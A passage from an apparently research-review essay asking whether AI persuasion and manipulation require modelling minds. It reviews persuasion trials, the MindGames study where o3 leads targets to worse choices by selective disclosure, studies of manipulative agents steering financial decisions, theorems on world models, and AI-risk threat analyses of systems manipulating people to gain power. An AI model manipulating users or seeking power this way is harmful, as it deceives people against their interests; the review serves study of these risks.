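Comparing the instructions given to the model supports the same conclusion. One version told the model to draw out the participant's views and listen before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing. Another told it to connect the policy to the participant's moral values. Both make more use of the individual's mind than a list of facts does, and both did significantly worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Listening could still be useful. The conversations had at most ten turns, so a model that spent several of them asking questions had fewer left for arguments, and it may have been bad at deep canvassing.

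Hackenburg and colleagues think that the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation explains much of its persuasive effect. Across instructions, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, and instructions that add claims also change the conversation in other ways. The evidence that claims cause persuasion is therefore weaker than the evidence that the instructions do.

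#### Learning from who changed their minds

The system that picked replies is the part of the trial closest to a response model. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict belief change from the conversation so far, using 56,283 earlier conversations and a record of how far each participant's opinion had moved. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the predictor chose the one with the largest predicted change. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older and far larger GPT-4o.

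Response data can therefore improve a persuader without anyone explaining why one reply works better than another. But a language model wrote the replies, and the predictor that chose between them was another language model, so even the selection step drew on general knowledge of people as well as on the recorded responses. The researchers suggest that commercial models may have gained less because they write more consistent replies, which leaves the predictor less to choose between.

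### GPT-4 in a debate

A smaller trial seemed to contradict the finding on personal data. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued for a randomly assigned side against either GPT-4 or another person. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

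When GPT-4 had personal data about the people it debated, their odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher than when they debated a human without the data (95 per cent interval 26 to 161). Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22 per cent (−16 to 77), which is compatible with no difference from a human. People who had the data about their opponents did no better than people who did not.

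Salvi and colleagues prominently report that, when two debaters are not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with personal data beats a human without it 64 per cent of the time (an odds ratio of 1.81, giving 1.81/2.81). Because this comparison changes both the debater and the access to data, isolating the value of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it.

The article originally gave a p-value of 0.04 for that comparison. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) attributes this figure to a calculation error. The data raised the odds by 48.7 per cent, with an interval from −2.9 to 127.6 and a corrected p-value of 0.07. By the same conversion, GPT-4 with the data would beat GPT-4 without it 60 per cent of the time, with a plausible range of 49 to 69 per cent. Salvi and colleagues now say that this comparison alone cannot establish an advantage for personalisation.

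The error matters because readers had already drawn the stronger conclusion. A survey of the field, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), noted that GPT-4 without personal information had not significantly outperformed humans in the working paper, and inferred that personalisation was crucial. That does not follow, because one version of GPT-4 can differ significantly from humans while another does not, even if the two versions do not differ significantly from each other.

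#### How the design could explain the difference

The two trials may not disagree, because Salvi and colleagues' confidence interval for the benefit of personal data includes both a large gain and one as small as Hackenburg and colleagues found. Salvi and colleagues held 150 debates in each condition. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.32 standard deviations, and would usually not detect a much smaller one.

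If knowing the person really did help more in the debates, the format could be the reason. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages, whereas the newer GPT-4o in the *Science* trial, when told to use facts, made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Knowing the person may help a model choose the right argument, which matters less when it has room to make many.

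An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 20 arguments for a policy and each person would find four of them convincing, but not the same four. A persuader who knows nothing about the person has a 20 per cent chance of convincing them with one argument, 51 per cent with three and 96 per cent with ten. Perfect knowledge of the person would raise each of these figures to 100 per cent. That would make a persuader with one argument five times as likely to succeed, but would add only four percentage points for a persuader with ten.

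The tasks and outcome measures also differ. Salvi and colleagues had people argue publicly for an assigned side, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to move further towards that side. A persuader therefore first has to overcome the effect of the person's own arguments. In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, nobody had to defend a position, and the 100-point scale could register small movements that a five-point scale would miss.

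### Expert persuaders and the volume of claims

Human experts have theory of mind and long practice in using it, so a contest between them and a language model is another way to see what understanding a person is worth. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, they told leading AI models to persuade by providing information. The models moved people further than every group of human persuaders did:

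- 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers
- 5.6 points further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament
- 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions
- 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost 4.2 points and did exactly as well as debaters who had practised for eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI. Its claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Participants rated how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were about 12 points lower out of 100, and how well their partner understood them 7 points lower.

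This is good evidence that the AI's advantage depends on how much it can write. It is less clear that the number of claims explains the advantage, because a longer message also leaves more room for sympathy and for answers to objections. The extra 25 claims added about 0.17 points each, compared with 0.30 in the earlier trial, where conversations contained far fewer. The example of the 20 arguments would predict such diminishing returns, but the two trials differ in too many ways for this comparison to be a test. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the same explanation, that more claims make a person more likely to meet one she is receptive to, and say their data cannot distinguish it from others. One could test it by giving personal data to both the limited and the unlimited AI. If volume replaces knowledge of the person, the data should help the limited AI more.

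For 71 per cent of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. This comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised ones, because the persuaders chose their own approach and may have turned to listening when a partner seemed hard to persuade.

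The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation with either an AI or a canvasser, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI was told to explain what a donation would achieve, a strategy that does not depend on who the donor is.

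Most of these effects faded. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked for a quarter of an hour, which few people would do with an unsolicited political chatbot.

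#### Persuasion or manipulation?

A model that changes minds by supplying relevant facts is not manipulating anyone under the opening section's definition, but some of the claims in these trials were false. In the *Science* trial, fact-checking software rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent when the researchers told it to use information and 78 per cent under other instructions. Participants in the 2026 experiments seemed largely unable to tell when claims were false. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they felt their partner had made things up. False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

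False claims do not seem to make the models persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. So the false claims look like a by-product of producing many claims quickly. They still weaken people's judgement, and a developer who trains a model only to persuade does nothing to discourage false claims.

### A game that requires finding out what someone wants

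A persuader can argue about immigration or tax without learning anything about the listener. Moore and colleagues designed a game called MindGames to test whether language models can use theory of mind when they have to. They study planning theory of mind, which means planning how to change someone's beliefs and desires using an understanding of how these cause behaviour.

The persuader has to get a target to choose proposal A over proposals B and C. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, so there are nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and the target knows five. At first the target prefers C. If she learns everything, she will prefer B. She will choose A only if she learns two particular facts and does not learn two others that favour B. The two she must learn might be that A speeds up development,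 which she wants, and that C reduces safety, which she also cares about. A persuader who succeeds has led her, by leaving facts out, to a worse choice than she would have made with full information.

Guessing rarely works. A persuader who makes n random disclosures, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then including both helpful ones. Their product peaks at 7.5 per cent, when n = 6. The persuader can see what the target knows and wants in the "revealed" version of the game, but has to find out by asking in the "hidden" version.

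The first trial, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind* (2025), used a scripted target, and people did significantly better than OpenAI's o1-preview. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trial with o3, a later OpenAI model, and added two experiments with human targets. In one, the targets played a role with assigned preferences and could earn a dollar for making the choice that best fitted those preferences. In the other, they followed their own preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

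| Target | What the target knows and wants | Human persuaders succeeded | o3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted program | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Scripted program | Revealed | 22% | 65% |
| Person playing a role | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| Person playing a role | Revealed | 35% | 66% |
| Person with her own preferences | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| Person with her own preferences | Revealed | 54% | 94% |

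#### Against the scripted target

The program always chose whatever best fitted its preferences and the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything. When its preferences were hidden, o3 did no better than chance. o3 asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game compared with 6.1) and disclosed twice as many facts (5.3 compared with 2.5). Disclosing facts indiscriminately is a bad tactic in this game because some of them help the other side.

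Here, being told the target's beliefs and desires raised o3's success from 6 to 65 per cent, which shows that o3 can work out what to say from such a description. It usually failed when it had to find out this information itself and then act on it. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 relies on associations between situations and tactics, without a model of how mental states cause behaviour. They acknowledge other explanations, such as difficulty planning several steps ahead or dealing with an unusually unhelpful partner. The model dates from April 2025, and later ones may ask better questions.

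#### Against people

When the target was a person playing a role, o3 succeeded in about half of the hidden games, although it asked only 0.4 questions per game. Moore and colleagues then worked out what the scripted program would have chosen after the same conversations. They found that o3 would have persuaded the program in only 2 per cent of them, so its success with people did not come from selecting the right facts.

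Part of the explanation is that when two options looked equally good, the program stuck with its first choice, while people often took the one the persuader wanted. People's choices matched the program's in 61 per cent of games, were different but equally good in 20 per cent, were better in 19 per cent, and were almost never worse. Much of o3's success with these targets therefore came from people going along with suggestions that left them no worse off. Targets with their own preferences could also change their minds about what mattered, and o3 sometimes tried to make them do so, for example by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

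It is less certain whether information about the target helps against people. The improvement from 51 to 66 per cent in the role-playing experiment was not statistically significant. The increase from 43 to 94 per cent in the last experiment was significant, but it is based on 23 hidden games and 18 revealed ones, and it is no longer significant under looser exclusion rules. Moore and colleagues excluded more than half of the games in both experiments, mostly because the target's first choice did not fit her assigned or stated preferences.

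Still, the pattern is consistent with the political trials, because information about a person is most valuable when saying the wrong thing has serious consequences. In a chat about tax policy, an irrelevant fact wastes a few seconds, but in MindGames a badly chosen fact can lose the game. Negotiations and confidence tricks may be more like MindGames, because one careless remark can give the other person a reason to walk away.

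### Choices that harm the chooser

Most persuasion trials measure changes in opinion, which need not harm anyone. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), a trial by Sabour and colleagues, tested whether talking to an AI agent affected participants' financial and emotional decisions. Those who talked to a manipulative agent made harmful choices at substantially higher rates than those who talked to a neutral one. They were more susceptible in financial decisions, perhaps because people trust a machine's advice about numbers. A hidden incentive was enough to make an agent harmful, even if it wasn't explicitly designed to manipulate users. The trial shows that a model can steer people against their interests, but it didn't vary how much the agents knew about the user, so it doesn't show how much a model needs to know to do this.

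Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) sets out a way to study both how a model tries to influence people and whether it succeeds. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, and some of the decisions have real stakes. They measure "efficacy", whether the model changes what people believe or do, separately from "propensity", how often it uses manipulative tactics. A chatbot that constantly invents deadlines but never changes a decision would have high propensity and low efficacy. Trials need both measures to distinguish manipulation from steering. The researchers also look for links between particular tactics and participants' choices.

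### What the models already know about people

All these trials are open to a serious objection, because their language models, like those in the forecasting and training studies, had already learned about people from text. They may understand people in general so well that a few facts about one person add little. An experienced salesman might sell no more after reading a customer's file, but that wouldn't mean he didn't understand customers.

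The objection is right that the trials measure what a language model gains from extra information. Even without that information, the model starts with more than a record of responses, as did the writer of the charity's letters. A small effect of personal data therefore shows that a persuader can do without most facts about the individual, but not that it could do without a general understanding of people. Only tests of the models themselves can show whether they contain anything like that understanding.

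People also reveal information about themselves during a conversation. In MindGames, human targets sometimes volunteered what they cared about, so o3 had less need to ask. A participant in a political chat who says she worries about her rent has told the model something more useful than her age. The model may therefore have had plenty of personal data by the third message, even in the group where it was given none.

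Comparing conversations with fixed messages gives some idea of how much language models gain from learning about a person as they talk. In the *Science* trial, a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41 per cent, more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. These figures imply that the message moved people by about 7.2 points and the conversation by about 10.1. The same calculation for GPT-4.5 gives about 6.9 and 10.5. The messages therefore achieved roughly two thirds of the conversations' effect. What the models learned about people while talking to them can explain at most about the remaining third, unless conversation also has drawbacks that hide part of the benefit. The true share is probably smaller, because a conversation also contains more arguments and holds people's attention for longer.

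A better test, which none of these trials ran, would remove everything about participants' values, feelings and circumstances from their messages before the model saw them, but keep their questions and factual objections. If persuasion then fell sharply, the models must have been relying on what people reveal about themselves.

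## Tests of the models themselves: do they learn about minds anyway?

People act on what they believe and want, so any model that predicts their actions well enough may have to contain a model of their minds, even if nobody has labelled it as one. If so, the adversaries and recommenders in the earlier experiments worked by modelling minds implicitly, and there is little point in asking whether a system could manipulate people without doing so. Several theorems seem to support this view, and researchers have also looked for evidence of it in trained networks.

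### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a regulator that responds to events in a system, as a hunter adjusts his aim to a passing pheasant. The event and the response together determine an outcome. They count the regulator as successful if it keeps the variation in outcomes, measured by entropy, as low as possible.

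In their proof, a regulator that sometimes answers the same event with different responses that lead to different outcomes is not optimal, because it could make the outcomes less varied by using one of those responses more often. An optimal regulator can therefore use several responses to an event only if they all lead to the same outcome, and in that case it can drop all but one. This leaves a rule that assigns one response to each event, and Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system.

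Such a rule need not contain any information about the system. Suppose a charity has a telephone script that persuades everyone who hears it. The rule "always read the script" assigns one response to each kind of person and always produces the same outcome, so it counts as a model of donors. A script that everyone refused would also count, because its outcome would always be the same too. Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that their theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators, and that more complicated ones might do equally well without being models. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the proof relies on premises that are highly unlikely to hold in practice.

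Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that applies to all good regulators. They call an agent a good regulator if, from at least one starting point, it keeps conditions within acceptable limits indefinitely, as a thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. They show that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as it receives new input.

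However, these beliefs may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues compare a doorstop with a detective. An observer can credit the doorstop with a belief, but it has only one internal state, so that belief never changes, whereas the detective's beliefs change with every clue. After its trial, the headline algorithm resembles the doorstop, because it shows everyone the same headline whatever they do. The adversary in the two-button game is more like the detective, because it tracks each player's choices. Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers both extremes, so it doesn't establish whether a particular system models people in any interesting sense. They also stress that different observers might choose different interpretations of the same system.

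### Agents that cope with change

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes nearly optimal decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, meaning a model of which variables affect which others and how strongly. The closer the agent's decisions are to optimal, the more accurate its causal model must be.

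The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's decisions. In an invented example, an agent bets at even odds on whether a shopper will buy a coat after a price rise. Only 20 per cent of shoppers buy at the new price, so the agent bets against a purchase. An investigator then tells the agent that, with probability r, somebody will make the shopper buy the coat regardless. The chance of a purchase is now 0.2(1 − r) + r, which passes one half when r is 0.375. A perfect agent changes its bet at that point, so an investigator who sees the change can calculate the original 20 per cent. By repeating this at other prices, the investigator can learn how price affects purchases.

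The theorem also covers causes that the agent can't observe, which could include beliefs. An agent that responded well to every change in what people believed would have to model how beliefs affect what they do. This is the best theoretical support for the idea that good prediction requires a model of minds, but it depends on demanding assumptions:

- The agent must do well under a very large set of changes, which together affect every variable in its environment.
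- It must do so immediately, without retraining, when told what has changed.
- Its decisions must not affect the parts of the environment that determine how well it does.

The third assumption excludes steering, because a persuader acts to change the person. Richens and Everitt made this assumption mainly to simplify the proof, and expected that others could remove it. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the result to sequences of decisions in which the agent affects its environment.

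The stronger reason the theorem doesn't apply to a narrow system is that the system doesn't meet the first two assumptions. If readers grow suspicious of sensational headlines, the headline algorithm receives no information about the change. It keeps showing those headlines until clicks fall, then learns from the new clicks. It never has to respond well to a change before that change appears in its data, so it doesn't need a model of why readers click. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that handle fewer changes will still have some causal knowledge, so the amount of modelling a system needs should grow with the range of changes it can handle.

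### Agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem about agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment. If an agent is reasonably good at goals that take several steps, its choices must contain an approximate model of how the environment responds to each action.

An investigator can extract this model by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, the investigator might ask a message-sending agent to aim for either at most k replies or more than k replies to its next 100 messages, and to signal its choice by its first action. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely. If it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 5, the reply rate must be about 5 per cent.

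Suppose the agent's chance of achieving any goal of up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If an action leads to some result with probability p, the error in the extracted estimate of p is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)])

For a reply rate of 5 per cent, goals of up to 101 steps and a δ of 0.1, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 3.2 percentage points. This bound is too loose to distinguish a 4 per cent reply rate from a 6 per cent one, a difference that the messaging app in the theory section could exploit. Lowering the bound to half a point would require an agent that was equally good at goals of more than 4,200 steps. The theorem therefore guarantees little about uncommon responses unless the agent is extremely capable.

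The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, that the environment's rules never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. None of these assumptions fits people well. Nobody can see another person's beliefs directly, and someone who has heard a secret can't go back to never having heard it. But hidden states may not rule out the theorem's conclusion, because *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random.

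Agents with a single, immediate goal are a more reliable exception. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at immediate goals without its choices revealing anything about how likely any particular result is. The app in the theory section would send morning users message B whether the sign-up rates for B and A were 5 and 3 per cent or 90 and 10 per cent. It stores estimates of these rates, but it would work just as well with only the rule "B in the morning, A in the evening".

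Even for a general agent, the theorem guarantees only a model that gives the chance of each next state after each action. If the environment is a person and the states are her visible behaviour, this is a response model and needs no variable for her beliefs. Richens and colleagues say that they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan, and that they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

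*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* examines an agent that has only its own experience to go on, whereas the agent in the earlier theorems is told its goal or what has changed. Anything this agent learns about its environment must therefore be in its memory. A persuader talking to a stranger is in a similar position. He has to work out what kind of person she is, and some record of her replies would have to serve as her profile.

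### Networks trained to watch others

The theorems do not establish whether any particular system learns about minds, so researchers have also tested trained networks. In 2018, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced ToMnet, a network that learns to predict what simulated agents will do from observations of their behaviour. *Theory of Machine Networks* (Mahdavian and Diehl Martinez, 2018) explains that ToMnet compresses an agent's past behaviour into one list of numbers, called the agent's character, and its behaviour in the current episode into another, called its mental state. ToMnet uses both lists to predict what the agent will do next. Its designers named the lists but did not specify what information each should contain.

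ToMnet learned to separate different types of agent, and it passed some false-belief tests. In the best-known test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Children pass if they expect Sally to look in the basket, where she still believes the marble is. ToMnet was trained only on behaviour, so its passing tests like this suggests that a sequence model can develop something that works like an implicit model of belief.

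However, a simpler rule would also pass. If agents usually return to where they last saw an object, a network can learn this pattern and correctly predict that Sally will go to the basket. The rule's predictions differ from those of a model of her belief only in less familiar cases. If Anne telephones Sally to say that she has moved the marble to the box, Sally should go there, but the rule predicts that she will go to the basket, where she last saw the marble.

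Mahdavian and Diehl Martinez used a similar design to predict cars in a driving simulator. They collected more than 60,000 pairs of control inputs and resulting movements from 54 cars, trained the network on 42 of the cars and tested it on the other 12. The network predicted the new cars' movements almost perfectly, and its internal representations of sport utility vehicles clustered together, probably because of their weight. Although the study was small and used a single track, it shows that a network can sort mindless things into types and track their changing state. ToMnet's ability to separate types of agent is therefore not evidence that it represents beliefs.

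### Reading and changing internal states

To find out what a network represents, researchers can train a probe, a small model that tries to predict a chosen fact from the network's internal numbers. They can then change those numbers and see whether the network's output changes accordingly. Richens and Everitt describe how Li and colleagues (2022) did this with a network they trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A probe could recover the position of the pieces from the network's internal numbers. When the researchers changed those numbers to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training data.

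The second step is essential. Richens and colleagues point out that when researchers train a probe on labelled examples, it can be unclear whether the model of the world is in the network, the probe or both together. For example, a probe might learn to output "she thinks the shop has closed" from a network that records only the time since her last visit.

The probe for Othello was also easier to check than one for beliefs would be, because anyone can look at the board. Researchers who try to read a user's beliefs from a chatbot's internal states can check the result only if they know what the user believes, and her answer when they ask is only more behaviour.

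### Language models and false-belief stories

Researchers have tested language models on written versions of false-belief tasks. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results. Michal Kosinski, and separately James Strachan and colleagues, reported that some models did about as well as people. Tomer Ullman found that models failed when he made trivial changes to the tasks, and several other groups found that models scored below people on larger sets of questions.

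An alteration of this kind might make the box and basket transparent, so that Sally can see the marble when she returns. A model that tracks what she can see should change its answer, but one that has memorised the usual story will still answer "basket". The studies that Doering and colleagues cite date from 2022 to 2024, and language models have improved a lot since, so these failures are weak evidence about current models. Memorisation is still a problem, though, because more text about the tests was available to train newer models.

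A model may also identify someone's belief without using it to predict what they will do. It might correctly answer that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, but then predict that she will look in the box. To persuade or deceive her, it would need to get that prediction right. In MindGames, o3 often succeeded with the scripted target when told what the target knew and wanted, but it rarely found this out for itself and acted on it. A test that only asks about beliefs would miss both failures.

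### A simulation with known beliefs

Doering and colleagues had no true labels for real people's beliefs, so they simulated people whose beliefs they could set. These simulated people walk around a map with 24 destinations in six categories, such as places to eat. Each walker has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that some destinations are closed. On each trip, she picks a category, chooses a destination in it that she believes is open, and takes close to the shortest route there.

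Their network receives some of a walker's earlier trips and the start of her current one. One part estimates her preferences and another her beliefs, and the researchers trained both on the true values. A third part predicts her destination using only those two estimates and the current path. The network is therefore an explicit model of minds, and the researchers can change an estimated belief or preference to see how the prediction changes.

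The network was not very good at inferring beliefs. It correctly judged whether a walker thought a destination was open 76 per cent of the time. But no walker believed that more than five of the 24 destinations were closed, so always answering "open" would have been right at least 79 per cent of the time. The network scored 33 on a measure of how well it found the false beliefs, where 0 means finding none and 100 is perfect.

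The network's predictions also hardly depended on its estimates of beliefs. When Doering and colleagues removed the part that produced them, the network's accuracy at predicting destinations stayed within one percentage point. Removing the part that estimated preferences instead made it much less accurate.

Changing the estimates gave a similar result. When the researchers replaced a walker's preferences with a simple preference for another category, the predicted chance that she would go to that category rose by about 34 percentage points. When they changed her belief about her actual destination to "closed", the predicted chance that she would go there fell by only 1.5 points for familiar walkers and 2.4 points for new ones. That chance should have fallen to zero, because these walkers never choose a place they believe is closed. For familiar walkers, the fall was no longer statistically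 significant once the researchers allowed for repeated trips by the same walker (p = 0.052).

The researchers trained this network's "belief" variable on actual beliefs, yet the network's predictions barely depend on it. Labelling a variable "belief" is therefore not enough to make a model reason from beliefs to actions. The dependence may be weak partly because false beliefs were rare in the training data. Doering and colleagues found that the network got better at identifying false beliefs when those beliefs were made more common.

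### Beliefs and their behavioural correlates

Records of real behaviour don't include labels for what people actually believed, so models can't be trained on or checked against such labels. Doering and colleagues argue that, without them, nobody can distinguish a model that infers mental states from one that has learned a behavioural correlate of those states.

Suppose a woman who used to buy coffee at the same café every morning has not been there for a week. A network that predicts her movements might contain a number that rises while she stays away and lowers the predicted chance of another visit. The number could represent her belief that the café has closed, a loss of interest in coffee, or the time since her last visit. All three interpretations fit her record and predict that she will stay away tomorrow.

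If a friend told her that the café was open, her response would help distinguish the two explanations. She would probably go back if she had thought it was closed, but not if she had lost interest in coffee. Doering and colleagues suggest using public announcements in this way. If people change their routes only after a transport company announces a disruption, the change probably reflects what they have come to believe. Such evidence is noisy for any one person but may be usable across many people.

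A café that only wants to forecast tomorrow's sales doesn't need to know why a customer stopped coming. If it wants her to return, the reason matters, because the message "we're still open" will work only on someone who thinks the café has closed. But the café could still measure the message's average effect with a randomised trial, without knowing what any customer believed.

### What explicit models add

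An explicit model can reduce the need for such experiments. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes how theory and data trade off in predicting which of two gambles people will choose. In a 2015 competition with only 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models by psychologists and economists generally beat standard machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning beat the psychological theories. With about 10,000 pairs, a neural network with no psychological assumptions beat every existing theory. However, a model that combined several classic theories eventually matched the network with far less data.

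Ho and Griffiths also say that machine learning systems can struggle to generalise from one domain to a related one, and that doing so requires the causal principles behind people's decisions. Doering and colleagues found some advantage in using estimated beliefs and preferences when walkers had combinations of false beliefs that were absent from the training data. Given a familiar walker's complete path, a network that had to base its prediction on these estimates identified the destination 52 per cent of the time. A network trained on the same labels but without this requirement did so 44 per cent of the time. The advantage may have come mostly from the preferences, since the test without beliefs used combinations that the network had already seen.

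Explicit variables also let researchers ask counterfactual questions, such as where a walker would go if she believed her usual café was closed, but the answers can be inaccurate. Doering and colleagues changed walkers' beliefs or preferences in both the network and the simulation, then compared the destinations. The network's top-ranked destination matched the simulated walker's in only 6 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the type of change and how common false beliefs were. This was better than chance but would be a poor basis for planning what to tell somebody.

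Sequence models such as Centaur and Dezfouli and colleagues' learner model can already do much of what a manipulator needs when situations repeat. An explicit model of minds is more useful when the manipulator wants to tell people something new and has no record of how anyone responded to anything similar. The manipulator must then either work out what people will believe and do, or test the message on enough of them to find out.

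## Threat analyses: does dangerous manipulation need general intelligence?

Writers on AI risk have worried for years that an AI system might talk people into giving it power. In early versions of this worry, the system was far more intelligent than any human, and manipulation was one of its many abilities. Later writers assumed less and less intelligence, and some described systems hardly more advanced than the headline algorithm.

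### From superpower to tool

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed several "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, social manipulation would help the AI escape human control, win support and get people to act in ways that served its goals. Bostrom listed strategising, the ability to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition, as a separate superpower. So a system could be very good at changing what people do without being able to work out whom to influence or for what purpose.

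Sotala argued in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) that an AI need not be superhuman at everything to be dangerous. It needs only certain "crucial capabilities", such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare, at a level that depends on the world's defences. He defines a catastrophe as ten million or more deaths, and notes that an agent with human-level intelligence could cause one if it controlled a nuclear arsenal.

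According to the chapter's abstract, crucial capabilities could emerge anywhere from near-term "narrow AI" to superintelligence. However, Sotala's summary, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, focuses on a "dumb" AI that still has general intelligence, and doesn't discuss models that have learned only how people respond. He argues that an AI could be dangerous without superhuman ability in every domain, but this doesn't establish that a purely statistical model could be dangerous.

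Daniel Kokotajlo went further in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* (2020), writing that persuasion is "not an AGI-complete problem", meaning that a system can be good at it without general intelligence. He argued that weak versions of most persuasion tools already existed, including A/B testing, feeds and chatbots, and that people could use them to spread an ideology.

Kokotajlo expected these tools to improve because some tactics work only in an exact form, which takes many attempts to find. He imagined a tool that had learned such a tactic for one demographic group. It would prompt people to reject an argument, challenge them to justify themselves, then express sympathy and change the subject. A week later, half of them would accept a claim that only 10 per cent would otherwise have accepted.

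By the formula used for the messaging app, confirming an effect that large would take only about 17 people in each group. Finding the tactic is harder. With five possible moves at each of three steps, there are 125 sequences, and testing them all would take about 2,100 people. With ten moves at each of six steps, there are a million sequences, and testing them all would take 17 million people. The true numbers would be higher, because testing so many sequences would also produce false positives. Trial and error can therefore find short tactics easily, but to find long ones it needs some way to generalise from one sequence to another.

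Kokotajlo himself expected progress to be slow and defences to improve. He put a 5 per cent chance on persuasion tools being a more important problem than AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, argues that persuasion might become dangerous before other abilities do because a conversation lasts minutes, the listener's attitude shows quickly, and developers can buy feedback. She calculates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats at $20 an hour. That is more than 500 times as many conversations as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their system for picking replies. She also guesses that persuading most people depends largely on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and feigned sympathy, and much less on careful, consistent argument.

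She estimated the chance that each of three systems would become technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave 15 per cent to an AI that about half of people would trust above all other sources after talking to it. She gave 30 per cent each to a companion with as much influence as an opinionated partner and an assistant that people let filter most of their information. She calls these numbers "very made-up".

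Barnes also gives reasons for doubt. Evolution has probably made people hard to manipulate, since being easy to manipulate would have harmed them. Only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. And what people say just after a conversation may not be what they believe or act on later, so the feedback that developers can buy is an imperfect measure of lasting influence.

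François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thought even less was necessary. Mind Matters' *AI Social Media Could Totally Manipulate You* (2018) quotes his warning that a feed could identify which content had shifted the views of people similar to a user, then show that user the same content. He was sceptical about superhuman general AI, but thought existing technology might well be enough for mass manipulation.

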